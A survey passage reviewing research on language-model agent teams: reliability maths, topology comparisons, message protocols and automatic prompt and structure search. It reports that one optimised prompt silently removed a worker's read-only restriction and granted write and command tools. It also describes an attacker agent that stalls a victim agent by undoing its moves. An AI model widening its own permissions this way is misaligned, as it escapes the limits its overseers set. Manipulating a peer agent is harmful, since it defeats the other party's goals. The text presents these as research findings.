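Messages let agents work at the same time, keep their contexts free of one another's search logs, and check work without seeing the author's reasoning. But senders leave out details, readers repeat mistakes, and agents wait for one another. Each message also uses tokens when an agent writes it and again for each agent that reads it.

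### Errors in a chain

Suppose a task has ten steps in sequence, each step goes right 95 per cent of the time, and one error spoils the result. The chance of success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Handovers aside, a ten-step task with a 0.60 chance of success has the same chance whether one agent takes all ten steps or ten agents take one each. Handing over the work can only lower that chance. If each of the nine handovers in a ten-agent chain loses something vital 2 per cent of the time, the chance of success drops to 0.60 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.50.

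Now suppose a checker looks at every step, catches and repairs half the errors, and never damages correct work. Each step then fails 2.5 per cent of the time, and

0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The gain depends on the checker not sharing the worker's misconceptions. A single check at the end that repaired half of all failed runs would do about as well, with 80 per cent of runs succeeding, but the checker would have to find the fault among ten steps.

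### How much faster a team can be

If a job takes one agent ten hours, and 80 per cent of it consists of parts that agents can do at the same time, eight agents finish those eight hours of work in one. The other two hours still take two, so the job takes three hours and the team is 3.3 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, from the design of parallel computers:

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*),

where *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel and *n* is the number of agents. Even with unlimited agents, this job could go only five times as fast. The law also leaves out messages. Half an hour of coordination would reduce the speed-up from 3.3 to 2.9.

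In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, of which 18 were independent in the most parallel version and 16 depended on one another in the most serial version. Teams gained most on the parallel version, as the law predicts, although the GPT and Gemini teams stayed below the law's limit.

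Teams were much faster when their subtasks were assigned in advance, with a median speed-up over all runs of 1.36. When agents chose their own subtasks and messaged one another about it, the median was 0.88, which is slower than one agent. These agents overwrote each other's files and started on functions before the code they relied on existed. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 under fixed assignments. The number of possible conversations also grows quickly with team size. Eight agents form 28 pairs, while a coordinator with eight workers needs only eight links.

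Self-organising teams did have one advantage. When an agent was slow, others could take over its work, so the slowest agent typically finished 1.4 seconds behind the average, compared with 2.6 seconds under fixed assignments. Even with fixed assignments, teams working on serial tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a login fault has eight equally likely causes, two in each of four files, and a log shows which one is to blame. The log contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the cause. If a subagent reads the log and reports only which file is at fault, its report contains 2 bits. An agent that reads the log could name the cause every time, but an agent that reads only the report can name it at most half the time, however good its prompt. This is another example of the data processing inequality, under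 which a summary of the log cannot contain more information about the cause than the log does.

A team can still win if the single agent would have read the log badly. Tran and Kiela write the context that an agent effectively uses as *C̃*. For this context and the team's messages *M*, the inequality does not guarantee

*I*(*Y*; *C̃*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *Y* is the correct answer. A subagent with only the log to read may find a line that an agent with fifty files in its context overlooks. Length alone may not be enough to give the team an advantage, however. Heavily corrupted text let Tran and Kiela's team overtake the single agent, but extra irrelevant sentences did not.

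Their transcripts show that a team can lose information. Of 1,175 questions, a chain of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong, and the single agent correctly answered 124 that the chain got wrong. In 23 of those 124 cases, the chain had written the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, which helped when the single agent had stopped too early and hurt when the chain pursued irrelevant ones.

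*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) extends the argument to agents with private evidence. If that evidence reveals nothing about the answer beyond what all the agents already have, exchanging messages cannot add information. Extra computation may still help, but a single agent could also use it. Messages add information if the agents hold different facts. An outside check, such as a test run, also adds information. Mixing models can help too, because they make different errors.

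An agent may not realise that its fact matters, even when the team has the facts it needs. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. The answer can't be inferred at all from one or two of the numbers, only from all three, so an agent told to report only what seems relevant could reasonably stay silent.

### One agent with the same budget

A debate costs more than the number of agents suggests, because each agent reads what the others wrote. Let *r* be the length of a reply as a share of the tokens in one prompt and reply together. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and read only the previous round's messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate costs as much as

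*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent answers. With five agents and three rounds, this is 15 + 40*r*, so the fair opponent is a vote over somewhere between 15 and 55 answers, not five.

He applied this kind of accounting to nine published studies. Teams beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared when the baseline was a vote over several answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than votes and baselines with matched budgets. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average describes the collection, not the whole field. The result also depends on what counts as a team. He regards Tran and Kiela's chain as one agent thinking in stages, and excluding it moves their teams' average from 0.7 points behind to 0.2 points ahead.

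In one experiment, copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A debate among five agents scored 56.7 per cent with about 19,600 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1 per cent with 14,000. The difference in accuracy could be chance. But after the debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers.

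In another part of the experiment, five agents had to choose among four candidates and had good reason to share what they knew. All five knew the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six other facts together favoured the right candidate, but each agent knew only two of them.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with all ten facts | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate in which the messages came from unrelated questions | 24.8% |
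| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote over 30 answers, each from an agent with partial facts | 1.0% |

The debate beat the vote at nearly the same cost, but it did worse than guessing. At least one agent left out some of its private facts in 94 per cent of cases. Most agents began by naming the wrong candidate, and an agent whose four peers agreed on that candidate abandoned it only 4 per cent of the time. With irrelevant messages, it did so 63 per cent of the time. A current model would presumably do better than a small one from 2024, but where possible, a harness should still copy all the facts into one context rather than rely on agents to mention them.

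A single-agent baseline takes little effort to run. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) points out that when all agents run on one model, a single agent can play their roles in turn within one conversation and reuse the stored computation for text it has already read. Designs can also be compared fairly without equal budgets. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) separates the question of which design makes the best use of a fixed budget from the question of whether a design's accuracy justifies the resources it uses. A company willing to pay four times as much for a better answer needs the second comparison.

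### Five structures on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues' study is the largest comparison of topologies, and its latest version covers 260 configurations. These combine five arrangements (single, independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) with nine models on four benchmarks and eight models on two more. All arrangements had the same tools and task prompts. The table gives average success rates.

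| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralised, 27.8% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
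| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |

The financial questions split naturally among agents, with one reading the news, another reading the company's filings, a third studying its operations and a coordinator combining the findings. Crafting does not split this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

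The teams lost even though they took more turns. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but single agents averaged 7.2 turns, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The results for bugs and command-line tasks are rough because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often the teams fail. Independent teams, which had no vote to filter out mistakes, failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agents' 53.4 per cent. Centralised teams failed on 53.7 per cent.

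A coordinator did help with some kinds of error. Agents forgot an earlier fact in 8.3 per cent of runs with centralised teams, compared with at least 15.8 per cent for the single-agent baseline. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules, misread messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4 per cent of runs, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised teams.

Adding agents helped only up to a point. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising. Agents that use fewer tokens are also not necessarily productive.

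### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 coefficients that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model, the task and the structure. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained 37 per cent of the variation. A simpler equation using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination barely improved the predictions.

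The equation did better at ranking structures, picking the best one for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. When Kim and colleagues wrote about an earlier version with 180 configurations in January 2026, they described this as 87 per cent of "unseen tasks". In the latest version, they clarify that the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest. They give no success rate for entirely new benchmarks and say only that prediction is hard.

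The equation was also wrong about the best team for three new models on the web task, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that a hybrid team would do best, scoring 56 per cent, but the hybrids scored between 39 and 44 per cent, and a centralised or decentralised team did best with each model.

The study's best-known rule of thumb is that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. It comes from the part of the equation in which the benefit of extra agents is proportional to

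0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. This reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, or about 45 per cent. But the 0.040 could easily be zero or negative, so the threshold is uncertain. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, yet the term that passes their stricter statistical checks says only that tasks on which a single agent does well are also easier for teams. The term for saturation itself does not pass. The office tasks break the rule as well, since a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. A designer can reasonably use the rule to decide which teams to test first, but not to skip the test.

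### Finding faults from the topology

Topology can also help a developer work out why a team failed. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 851 transcripts already labeled with failures from the MAST list.

| Topology | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Chain | An early fact never reaches the later agents |
| Centralised | The coordinator's checks miss what the workers got wrong |
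| Decentralised | Agents wait for one another or confuse their roles |
| Shared channel that everyone reads | Later readers reinterpret what earlier messages meant |

In one team whose agents shared a channel, a reviewer asked that a file-transfer tool handle interrupted transfers. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and those tests passed the next review.

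They then had a small GPT model diagnose the failures. Its score, which averages accuracy over the 14 kinds of failure and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.173 to 0.350 when its prompt described the topology. A larger model without this added information scored 0.372. The prompt also included how often each failure had occurred under that topology in other transcripts, which may explain some of the gain. In the 851 transcripts, topology partly reflects which framework produced them, so the researchers built all four topologies in one framework and report similar patterns. The evidence for the pattern in decentralised teams comes only from these single-framework transcripts and other constructed ones.

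### Free text, fixed fields and typed messages

Once a topology allows one agent to message another, the message's format affects what the receiver can do with it. In the login review, the security reviewer might send the tests reviewer any of these.

| Format | Message |
|---|---|
| Free text | "A password change should end the other sessions." |
| Fixed fields | *Finding:* a password change leaves other sessions open. *Evidence:* session file, line 88. *Confidence:* high. |
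| Typed message | *Type:* request. *Content:* test whether a password change ends other sessions. *Reply to:* message 14. |

A free-text sentence about code could be a description of how it works, a complaint that it doesn't, or a request to fix it. Giving each message a type makes clear what the sender wants to happen. The harness can then list every unanswered request, which is difficult with free text. Fixed fields make the sender supply evidence, and a field for the sender's role can reduce echoing. But they can leave no room for information the designer did not foresee, so a field for other observations is useful. Software can also search for better formats and topologies.

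Typed messages are an old idea. KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, a later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, separate a message's type from its content. FIPA-ACL's types include *inform*, *request*, *agree*, *refuse* and *propose*. Other fields name the sender, the receiver, the language of the content and the conversation it belongs to. The standard defines the types by the agents' mental states. For example, an agent that sends *inform* must believe the content and intend the receiver to believe it too. This is hard to check for a language model, which may output a guess as readily as a fact.

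The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects models to tools and data. An MCP server lists its tools, with a description and an input format for each, and the harness calls them through structured messages. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, instead connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and other agents send it tasks and track their status, such as working, completed or failed.

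A2A's statuses serve some of the same functions as *agree* and *inform*, but the content of a message can still be ordinary prose. Neither protocol determines whether a claim is true, how a team should divide its work, or whose instructions take priority when two agents disagree, so a designer has to settle these questions in the prompts and the harness.

### Whether the field ignores its own history

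La Malfa and colleagues argue that developers of language-model teams are rediscovering problems that earlier research on multi-agent systems had already addressed. They criticise the lack of social training, environments built only for language models, agents that take turns when they should act independently, reliance on free text, and claims of emergent behaviour without measurements. They found only 22 papers that modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously, while one list of the field's papers has more than 1,400 entries. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour, only a few defined a clear way to measure it.

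The point about timing holds up best. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, agents overwrote files, which is a standard problem in distributed computing with standard remedies, such as locking a file while one agent edits it. The personal assistants that placed food orders before reading their messages had a similar problem. Current coding tools let agents work in parallel and message one another, so these remedies are more useful than they were when agents took turns.

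The evidence on social training is mixed. Agents that switch sides in a negotiation fit the criticism well. But La Malfa and colleagues themselves consider the reply that a simple orchestrating program may be enough. For shared coding work it often is, since teams with assigned subtasks beat teams that organised themselves. Training for cooperation has also begun, as with the coin-splitting agents, though it remains fragile. Riedl's number game answers the complaint about measurement, but only for one simple kind of coordination.

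La Malfa and colleagues want agents to exchange structured messages, and they cite A2A as a step in that direction. MCP and fixed reply formats have also moved practice that way, though free text remains common. Kim and colleagues object that some classical designs assumed structured messages, so those designs do not transfer directly to agents that communicate in natural language. La Malfa and colleagues did not test whether typed messages improve results. A designer could test this by running the same login review with and without a *request* type and counting the requests that nobody acts on.

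## Automatic search for prompts and team structures

Prompts, message formats and topologies offer too many options for a designer to test by hand. Researchers have therefore built prompt optimisers, programs that rewrite prompts and keep the versions that score better. Some also search for better team structures.

### Why searching for a team's prompts is hard

Let *π*₁, …, *π*ₙ be the system prompts of *n* agents, and let *μ* be the team's score on a task *x*, between 0 and 1. The optimiser looks for the prompts that maximise the average of

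*μ*(*x*; *π*₁, …, *π*ₙ)

over the kind of task the team will face, using at most *B* runs. In each run, the whole team works on one task and the harness scores the result. With ten candidate prompts per agent, three agents have 1,000 combinations and ten agents have 10 billion. A budget of 500 runs is enough to try 20 combinations on 25 tasks each.

The prompts also depend on one another. In this invented example, a reviewer reports to a coordinator, and the figures show how often the team reaches the right verdict.

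| | Coordinator expects free text | Coordinator expects labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer writes free text | 70% | 50% |
| Reviewer writes labelled fields | 50% | 80% |

A program that starts with free text and changes one prompt at a time stops at 70 per cent, because either change alone makes the team worse. The example also shows why credit assignment, working out how much each prompt contributed to a result, is difficult. The coordinator's new prompt lowers the score by 20 points with one version of the reviewer and raises it by 30 with the other, so its value depends on the reviewer. And when the team approves a faulty change, the score doesn't show whether the reviewer missed the fault or the coordinator ignored the reviewer's report.

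### How GEPA rewrites prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, deal with credit assignment by having a language model read the transcripts. Their optimiser works as follows.

1. It splits the example tasks into a practice set and a validation set, and scores the original prompts on every validation task.
2. It picks a candidate, which is a complete set of prompts for the system, and selects one prompt to revise. It takes the prompts in turn.
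3. It runs the system on a few practice tasks and records what the selected component read, wrote and did. It also records comments from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A second language model reads this record and rewrites the selected prompt.
5. The system tries the same practice tasks again. If the average score rises, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
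6. When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average.

In step 2, GEPA doesn't always pick the candidate with the best average. Suppose the pool for the login review contains three candidates.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

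If candidate A is best on three tasks and candidate B on one, GEPA builds on A three quarters of the time and on B one quarter. B may contain an instruction that A lacks, and a search that always built on A would lose that instruction. GEPA can also combine two candidates.

The rewritten prompts can be much longer than the originals. One system answered questions by searching twice. The original prompt for its second search just instructed the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version instructed the model to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

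On six tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, by an average of 6 per cent and used up to 35 times fewer runs. The systems tested had several prompts each, but the results don't show how well GEPA works for larger teams that exchange messages. GEPA assigns credit by reading transcripts and can get this wrong, for example by rewriting the reviewer's prompt in a round where the coordinator made the mistake. It could also get stuck at 70 per cent in the example above, because the first of the two necessary changes would fail the test in step 5.

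### MIPRO and other ways to assign credit

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which relies more on statistics. A language model first proposes several instructions for each prompt, and the optimiser collects worked examples that a prompt could include. MIPRO then tests combinations of instructions and worked examples on small batches of tasks and fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts how well untested combinations will score. Because MIPRO can change several prompts at once, it could go directly from 70 to 80 per cent in the example. It beat the alternatives on five of seven programs with Llama 3 8B, by up to 13 per cent in accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues later measured an overall gain of 13 per cent for GEPA and 5.6 per cent for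 MIPROv2, a newer version of MIPRO.

Two methods from 2026 are designed for teams. *MASPO* judges a prompt partly by whether it helps the next agents succeed, a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It reports an average accuracy gain of 2.9 over earlier optimisers. *MASPOB* chooses among ready-made prompts and uses a model of the team's topology to estimate how the prompts affect one another.

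### Prompt search in five team structures

MAS-PromptBench is the broadest test of prompt search in teams. Bai and Shi adapted GEPA and MIPRO for it. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode turned off, and a larger Qwen model rewrote their prompts. Each search used 25 practice tasks and 25 validation tasks, and the new prompts replaced the originals only if they did better in validation.

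The table shows how much GEPA raised or lowered scores on separate test tasks, in percentage points, for teams of four. Bai and Shi do not state how many test tasks they used, but the gaps between scores imply the numbers in the second column. On BFCL, for example, every score is a multiple of 4 per cent, which implies 25 tasks.

| Task | Likely test size | Single | Independent | Sequential | Centralised | Decentralised |
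|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 100 | +4 | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 100 | +13 | −1 | −1 | −9 | +12 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 100 | +2 | −16 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50 | 0 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| APPS (programs from descriptions) | 50 | +14 | +4 | +2 | +14 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 30 | −3 | −3 | −7 | +3 | 0 |
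| BFCL (calls to software functions) | 25 | +4 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| ToolHop (several tools in a row) | 100 | +2 | +6 | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| API-Bank (tools in a conversation) | 100 | +2 | +2 | +9 | −5 | +3 |
| **Average change** | | **+4.2** | **−0.5** | **+0.5** | **+1.6** | **+2.3** |
| **Average score, before → after** | | 49.9 → 54.1 | 58.3 → 57.8 | 58.4 → 58.9 | 56.2 → 57.8 | 59.0 → 61.3 |

Bai and Shi conclude that teams are harder to optimise than single agents. The single agent gained most on average, but it started lowest, and even with optimised prompts it scored below every team using its original prompts. The teams ran four agents, so this comparison does not control for computation. The zeros in the decentralised column probably mean that GEPA found no better prompts in validation, so the test used the original ones.

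In a second set of experiments, each structure except the single and independent ones ran in a different software framework. Averaged over the structures, prompt search added 4.3 points on tasks with tools, 3.7 on coding and 1.3 on reasoning. Bai and Shi think prompts can more easily improve steps such as function calls because the correct form is explicit. For instance, one optimised prompt for BFCL included an instruction to write 3.0 instead of 3 wherever a function expects a decimal number.

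The largest gain in the study was on BFCL, where optimisation raised the score of a sequential team in the CrewAI framework from 60 to 84 per cent. A sequential team in another framework, LangGraph, already scored 84 per cent with its original prompts, and optimisation lowered its score to 80. Much of the CrewAI team's gain may therefore have come from fixing a problem specific to that version.

### Which differences could be chance

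If a team's success rate is *p*₁ before optimisation and *p*₂ after, and each is measured on *m* separate tasks, the standard error of the change is

SE = √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*m*}.

For rates near 50 per cent, the standard error of a change is 7 percentage points with 100 tasks, 10 with 50, 13 with 30 and 14 with 25. It is 12 points for the 24-point gain and 6.5 for the 16-point loss on MATH, where the team's score fell from 76 to 60 per cent. Both changes are at least about two standard errors from zero, but they are the most extreme of roughly 70 comparisons, and chance alone would typically produce one change of about 2.5 standard errors among that many.

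The formula overstates the uncertainty if both tests used the same tasks, as they probably did here. If 20 of 100 task results change, with about as many gains as losses, the standard error is √20/100, or 4.5 points. By this estimate, the MATH loss may well be real. Bai and Shi suggest that uncoordinated changes to parallel agents can cancel each other out. But these agents do not read one another's messages, so their changes could cancel out only through the vote.

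Requiring new prompts to outscore old ones in validation reduces the risk of lower performance but can't prevent it. If two prompts each succeed half the time and runs are independent, the new one beats the old one on a batch of three practice tasks 34 per cent of the time. At that success rate, each score on 25 validation tasks has a standard error of about 10 points. If ten equally good candidates had independent errors of this size, the highest score would be about 15 points too high on average.

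The average gains are also uncertain. Across the nine tasks, the single agent gained 3.2 points more than the average of the four teams (standard error 1.7) and 1.9 points more than decentralised teams (standard error 1.8). This is weak evidence that teams are harder to optimise.

Different searches can also reach different prompts. Centralised teams on HotpotQA lost 9 points in the main experiment, but gained 1, 6 and 10 points when Bai and Shi searched again with three message formats. Decentralised teams gained 12 points in the main experiment and changed by −2, +8 and +1 in the new searches. A designer would need several searches per structure to tell a bad structure from an unlucky search.

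### Team size and message format

Bai and Shi also varied the number of agents on HotpotQA and LiveCodeBench. Averaged over four structures, GEPA's effect fell from +2.4 points with two agents to +0.6 with four, −0.9 with eight and −2.1 with ten. Much of this drop comes from centralised teams on HotpotQA, where GEPA changed scores by +5, −9, −9 and −12 points. Without them, the averages are +2.0, +2.0, +0.3 and −0.7. Gains may still shrink as teams grow, because a limited search budget has to cover more prompts, but two tasks are too few to show how fast.

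For message formats, the final score matters more to a designer than the gain. The table averages results for the same two tasks across the four team structures.

| Message format | Original prompts | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1% | 22.8% | 21.3% |
| Labelled slots | 18.6% | 21.0% | 23.4% |
| Machine-readable form | 17.9% | 22.1% | 24.1% |

Bai and Shi emphasise that the gains grow as messages become more structured, but the structured formats also started from lower scores. With GEPA, the machine-readable format gained 4.3 points and still finished slightly behind free text. With MIPRO, it finished 2.8 points ahead, although much of that lead came from one decentralised team on HotpotQA, which rose from 28 to 48 per cent.

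MIPRO may have had an advantage because it can add worked examples to the prompts, which could teach agents how to fill in the fields. It chose from three instructions and three sets of examples for each agent, which gives nine options per agent and 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations for a team of four. Each search tried only three of these combinations. The result gives designers a reason to include a filled-in example with any strict format, though Bai and Shi did not test examples separately from instructions.

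Developers should also read an optimised prompt before using it. In a bug-fixing team that Bai and Shi present, one worker's original prompt allowed it to read and search files but not edit them. The optimised prompt dropped that rule and listed tools for writing files and running commands, although the study was supposed to keep the tools fixed. The manager's new prompt no longer listed the tools for delegating work. The harness should therefore enforce permissions, because optimising a prompt only for a score does not ensure that the prompt preserves them.

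### Searching for prompts and structure together

A prompt that works in a chain may fail in a team where every agent communicates with every other, so some optimisers search for prompts and structure together. MASS, from *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), does this in three stages. It first optimises the prompts within small building blocks, such as a debate, then searches for a good arrangement of the blocks, and finally optimises the prompts again for the whole team. The last stage added about 2 per cent. In one search, debate was the best block in the first stage, but adding more parallel agents and combining their answers worked better in the second, so choosing a structure after the first stage would have led to the wrong one.

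TCP-MCP, by Xuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), changes prompts and links throughout the search.

1. It creates 16 varied teams and measures whether good designs tend to resemble one another. This determines how the early search combines them.
2. In each generation, it scores teams on accuracy, token use and the number of agents and links. It keeps eight, swaps groups of agents between them, and adds or removes agents and links. An agent that gets a new role also gets a new prompt.
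3. From the designs that offer the best tradeoffs, it selects one by a fixed rule and tests it on new questions.

Xuan and colleagues ran every method on DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives accuracy, with the number of tokens used during the test (in millions) in brackets. It leaves out tokens used during the search.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from one agent | 84.1% (3.4) | 54.4% (2.8) | 95.8% (0.2) |
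| Vote over one agent's answers | 90.4% (12.5) | 76.1% (45.7) | 96.1% (2.0) |
| G-Designer, which generates only the structure | 87.9% (28.0) | 79.3% (32.9) | 95.8% (4.4) |
| Random links | 90.4% (255) | 82.6% (331) | 95.8% (14.8) |
| Debate | 90.8% (404) | 83.7% (553) | 95.5% (24.6) |
| TCP-MCP | 90.0% (88.0) | 82.7% (97.3) | 96.6% (6.0) |

TCP-MCP beat G-Designer on all three benchmarks. Teams with random links were about as accurate as TCP-MCP but used 2.5 to 3.4 times as many tokens, so the search mainly reduced token use. On MMLU, a simple vote did slightly better than TCP-MCP with a seventh of the tokens. The case for a searched team is strongest on MMLU-Pro, where TCP-MCP beat the vote by 6.5 points with about twice the tokens.

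### When a standard structure is enough

Some optimisers design a new structure for every question. *Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such generated structures with three fixed ones: a chain, a star (with one agent at the centre) and a fully connected team. In seven settings, the best fixed structure came within 1.4 percentage points of every generated one tested. On MATH, the fully connected team beat all the generated ones.

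The best fixed structure differed by task. The fully connected team did best on MATH, the star on one coding test and the chain on MMLU, with gaps of up to 4.3 points. Yu and colleagues' method therefore learns to choose among six structures. It runs each structure on 50 training tasks, then uses the 300 results to select one for each new question in 2.4 milliseconds.

Yu and colleagues picked the best fixed structure after seeing the scores, which favours it a little. They also ran each configuration only once, usually on 200 tasks. At an accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error of a difference between two separate runs would be 3 points, so the estimates of 1.4 and 4.3 points are both imprecise. Their training data contained only six structures, which weakens their argument that useful structures form a short list because successful ones reduce to about six patterns.

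Papers that report larger gains from generated structures often compare them with something weaker than the best fixed team. In Yu and colleagues' main comparison, their method averaged 84.6 per cent over six tests, the strongest earlier generator 83.0, ordinary debate 79.8 and a single agent 77.6. The earlier generator therefore beat a single agent by 5.4 points but debate by only 3.2, and the comparison does not include the best of the three fixed structures.

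Generated structures may be more useful for saving tokens, although findings differ on how they do so. In *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design*, Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator for producing small teams with few links and cut token use by 20.5 per cent at about the same accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that teams with fewer links tended to use more tokens, because their agents wrote longer answers. Both findings can be true, because Yu and colleagues compared teams with the same number of agents, while the reward in the other study gave three times as much weight to removing agents as to removing links. In *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saved up to 40 per cent of tokens by starting each search from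 structures that had worked in other subjects.

Structure matters more when no agent has all the information. In Silo-Bench, each agent receives part of the data, and the team must combine the parts to answer. *QueenBee* (Tian, Yao and Cui, 2026) has a language model write small programs that determine who sends what to whom in each round. It keeps a record of earlier programs, why they failed and which changes helped, and the model uses this to write the next version. The table gives scores on 12 kinds of task that the search had not used, for teams of 2, 5 and 10 agents.

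| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed message pattern | 48 / 41 / 24% | 79 / 73 / 73% |
| Random search | 58 / 25 / 21% | 71 / 78 / 72% |
| QueenBee | 79 / 54 / 52% | 81 / 83 / 84% |

With ten agents, QueenBee beat the best fixed pattern by 28 points with one model and 11 with the other. Part of the gain came from better instructions. DeepSeek replaced a relay with one agent that gathers all the data and sends it to everyone, and it told agents to preserve the raw data, its order and its sources. The gpt-oss model kept the relay and gave vaguer instructions. In one test, information got lost and each of the five agents submitted a different wrong answer. Twelve kinds of task are a small sample, but the contrast with Yu and colleagues' results makes sense because their agents all received the same question.

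The three login reviewers all read the same code, so their designer could start by comparing a chain, a coordinator, a fully connected team and a vote in which the reviewers exchange no messages. The comparison needs more tasks than most of these studies used. At a success rate near 80 per cent, a 4-point difference equals two standard errors when each structure is tested on about 800 tasks of its own. If every structure reviews the same code changes and any two structures reach different verdicts on only one change in ten, about 250 changes are enough.

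## Testing the mathematical models on language models

Finding a good team by trial and error can take hundreds of test tasks. A mathematical model that predicted a team's behaviour from its prompts would save much of that work, provided it applies to language models. Experiments can test the model's assumptions, such as that an agent corrects a proposal more when it is further from the agent's target; its qualitative predictions, such as that the agent that pushes harder ends up closer to its target; and its numerical predictions, such as that a contract will settle at a quarter of the scale. Any one of these can hold without the others. Many models predict that two arguing agents will move closer together, so seeing that happen is weak evidence for any one of them.

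### GPT-5-mini as a calculator

Cosentino and colleagues tested their two-agent model on GPT-5-mini by having one agent attack the other. The attacker, U, knows the target and prompt geometry of its victim, W. U computes the direction *v* = S_WΔ in which W will pull the proposal away from U's target, then chooses a geometry that overwrites W's changes in that direction only.

In the maintenance contract, W's geometry was diag(3, 1) and the targets were (0, 0) and (1, 1), so *v* = (3, 1). With a step size of 0.1, W moves the proposal from (1, 1) to (0.7, 0.9). That change lies exactly along *v*, so U reverses all of it on its next turn. The contract alternates between these two points for ever, and W gets no closer to its own target. In general, the attack works if

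(I − ηS_U)S_WΔ = 0,

unless W can cover the whole gap in a single turn.

On every turn, GPT-5-mini received the formula for the gradient, the exact data matrices, and the current and all earlier proposals. It had to reply with a list of numbers, which a program outside the model multiplied by the step size and used to update the proposal. On average over 100 runs, the attacker reached its target and the victim stalled, as the formulas predict. This happened whether the two targets were at right angles, opposite or multiples of each other.

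This shows that GPT-5-mini can do the matrix arithmetic reliably enough over many turns. Its answers were noisy in the early steps, but this did not change the outcome because, in the mathematical model, later turns shrink an error in the proposal just as they shrink any other distance from the resting point.

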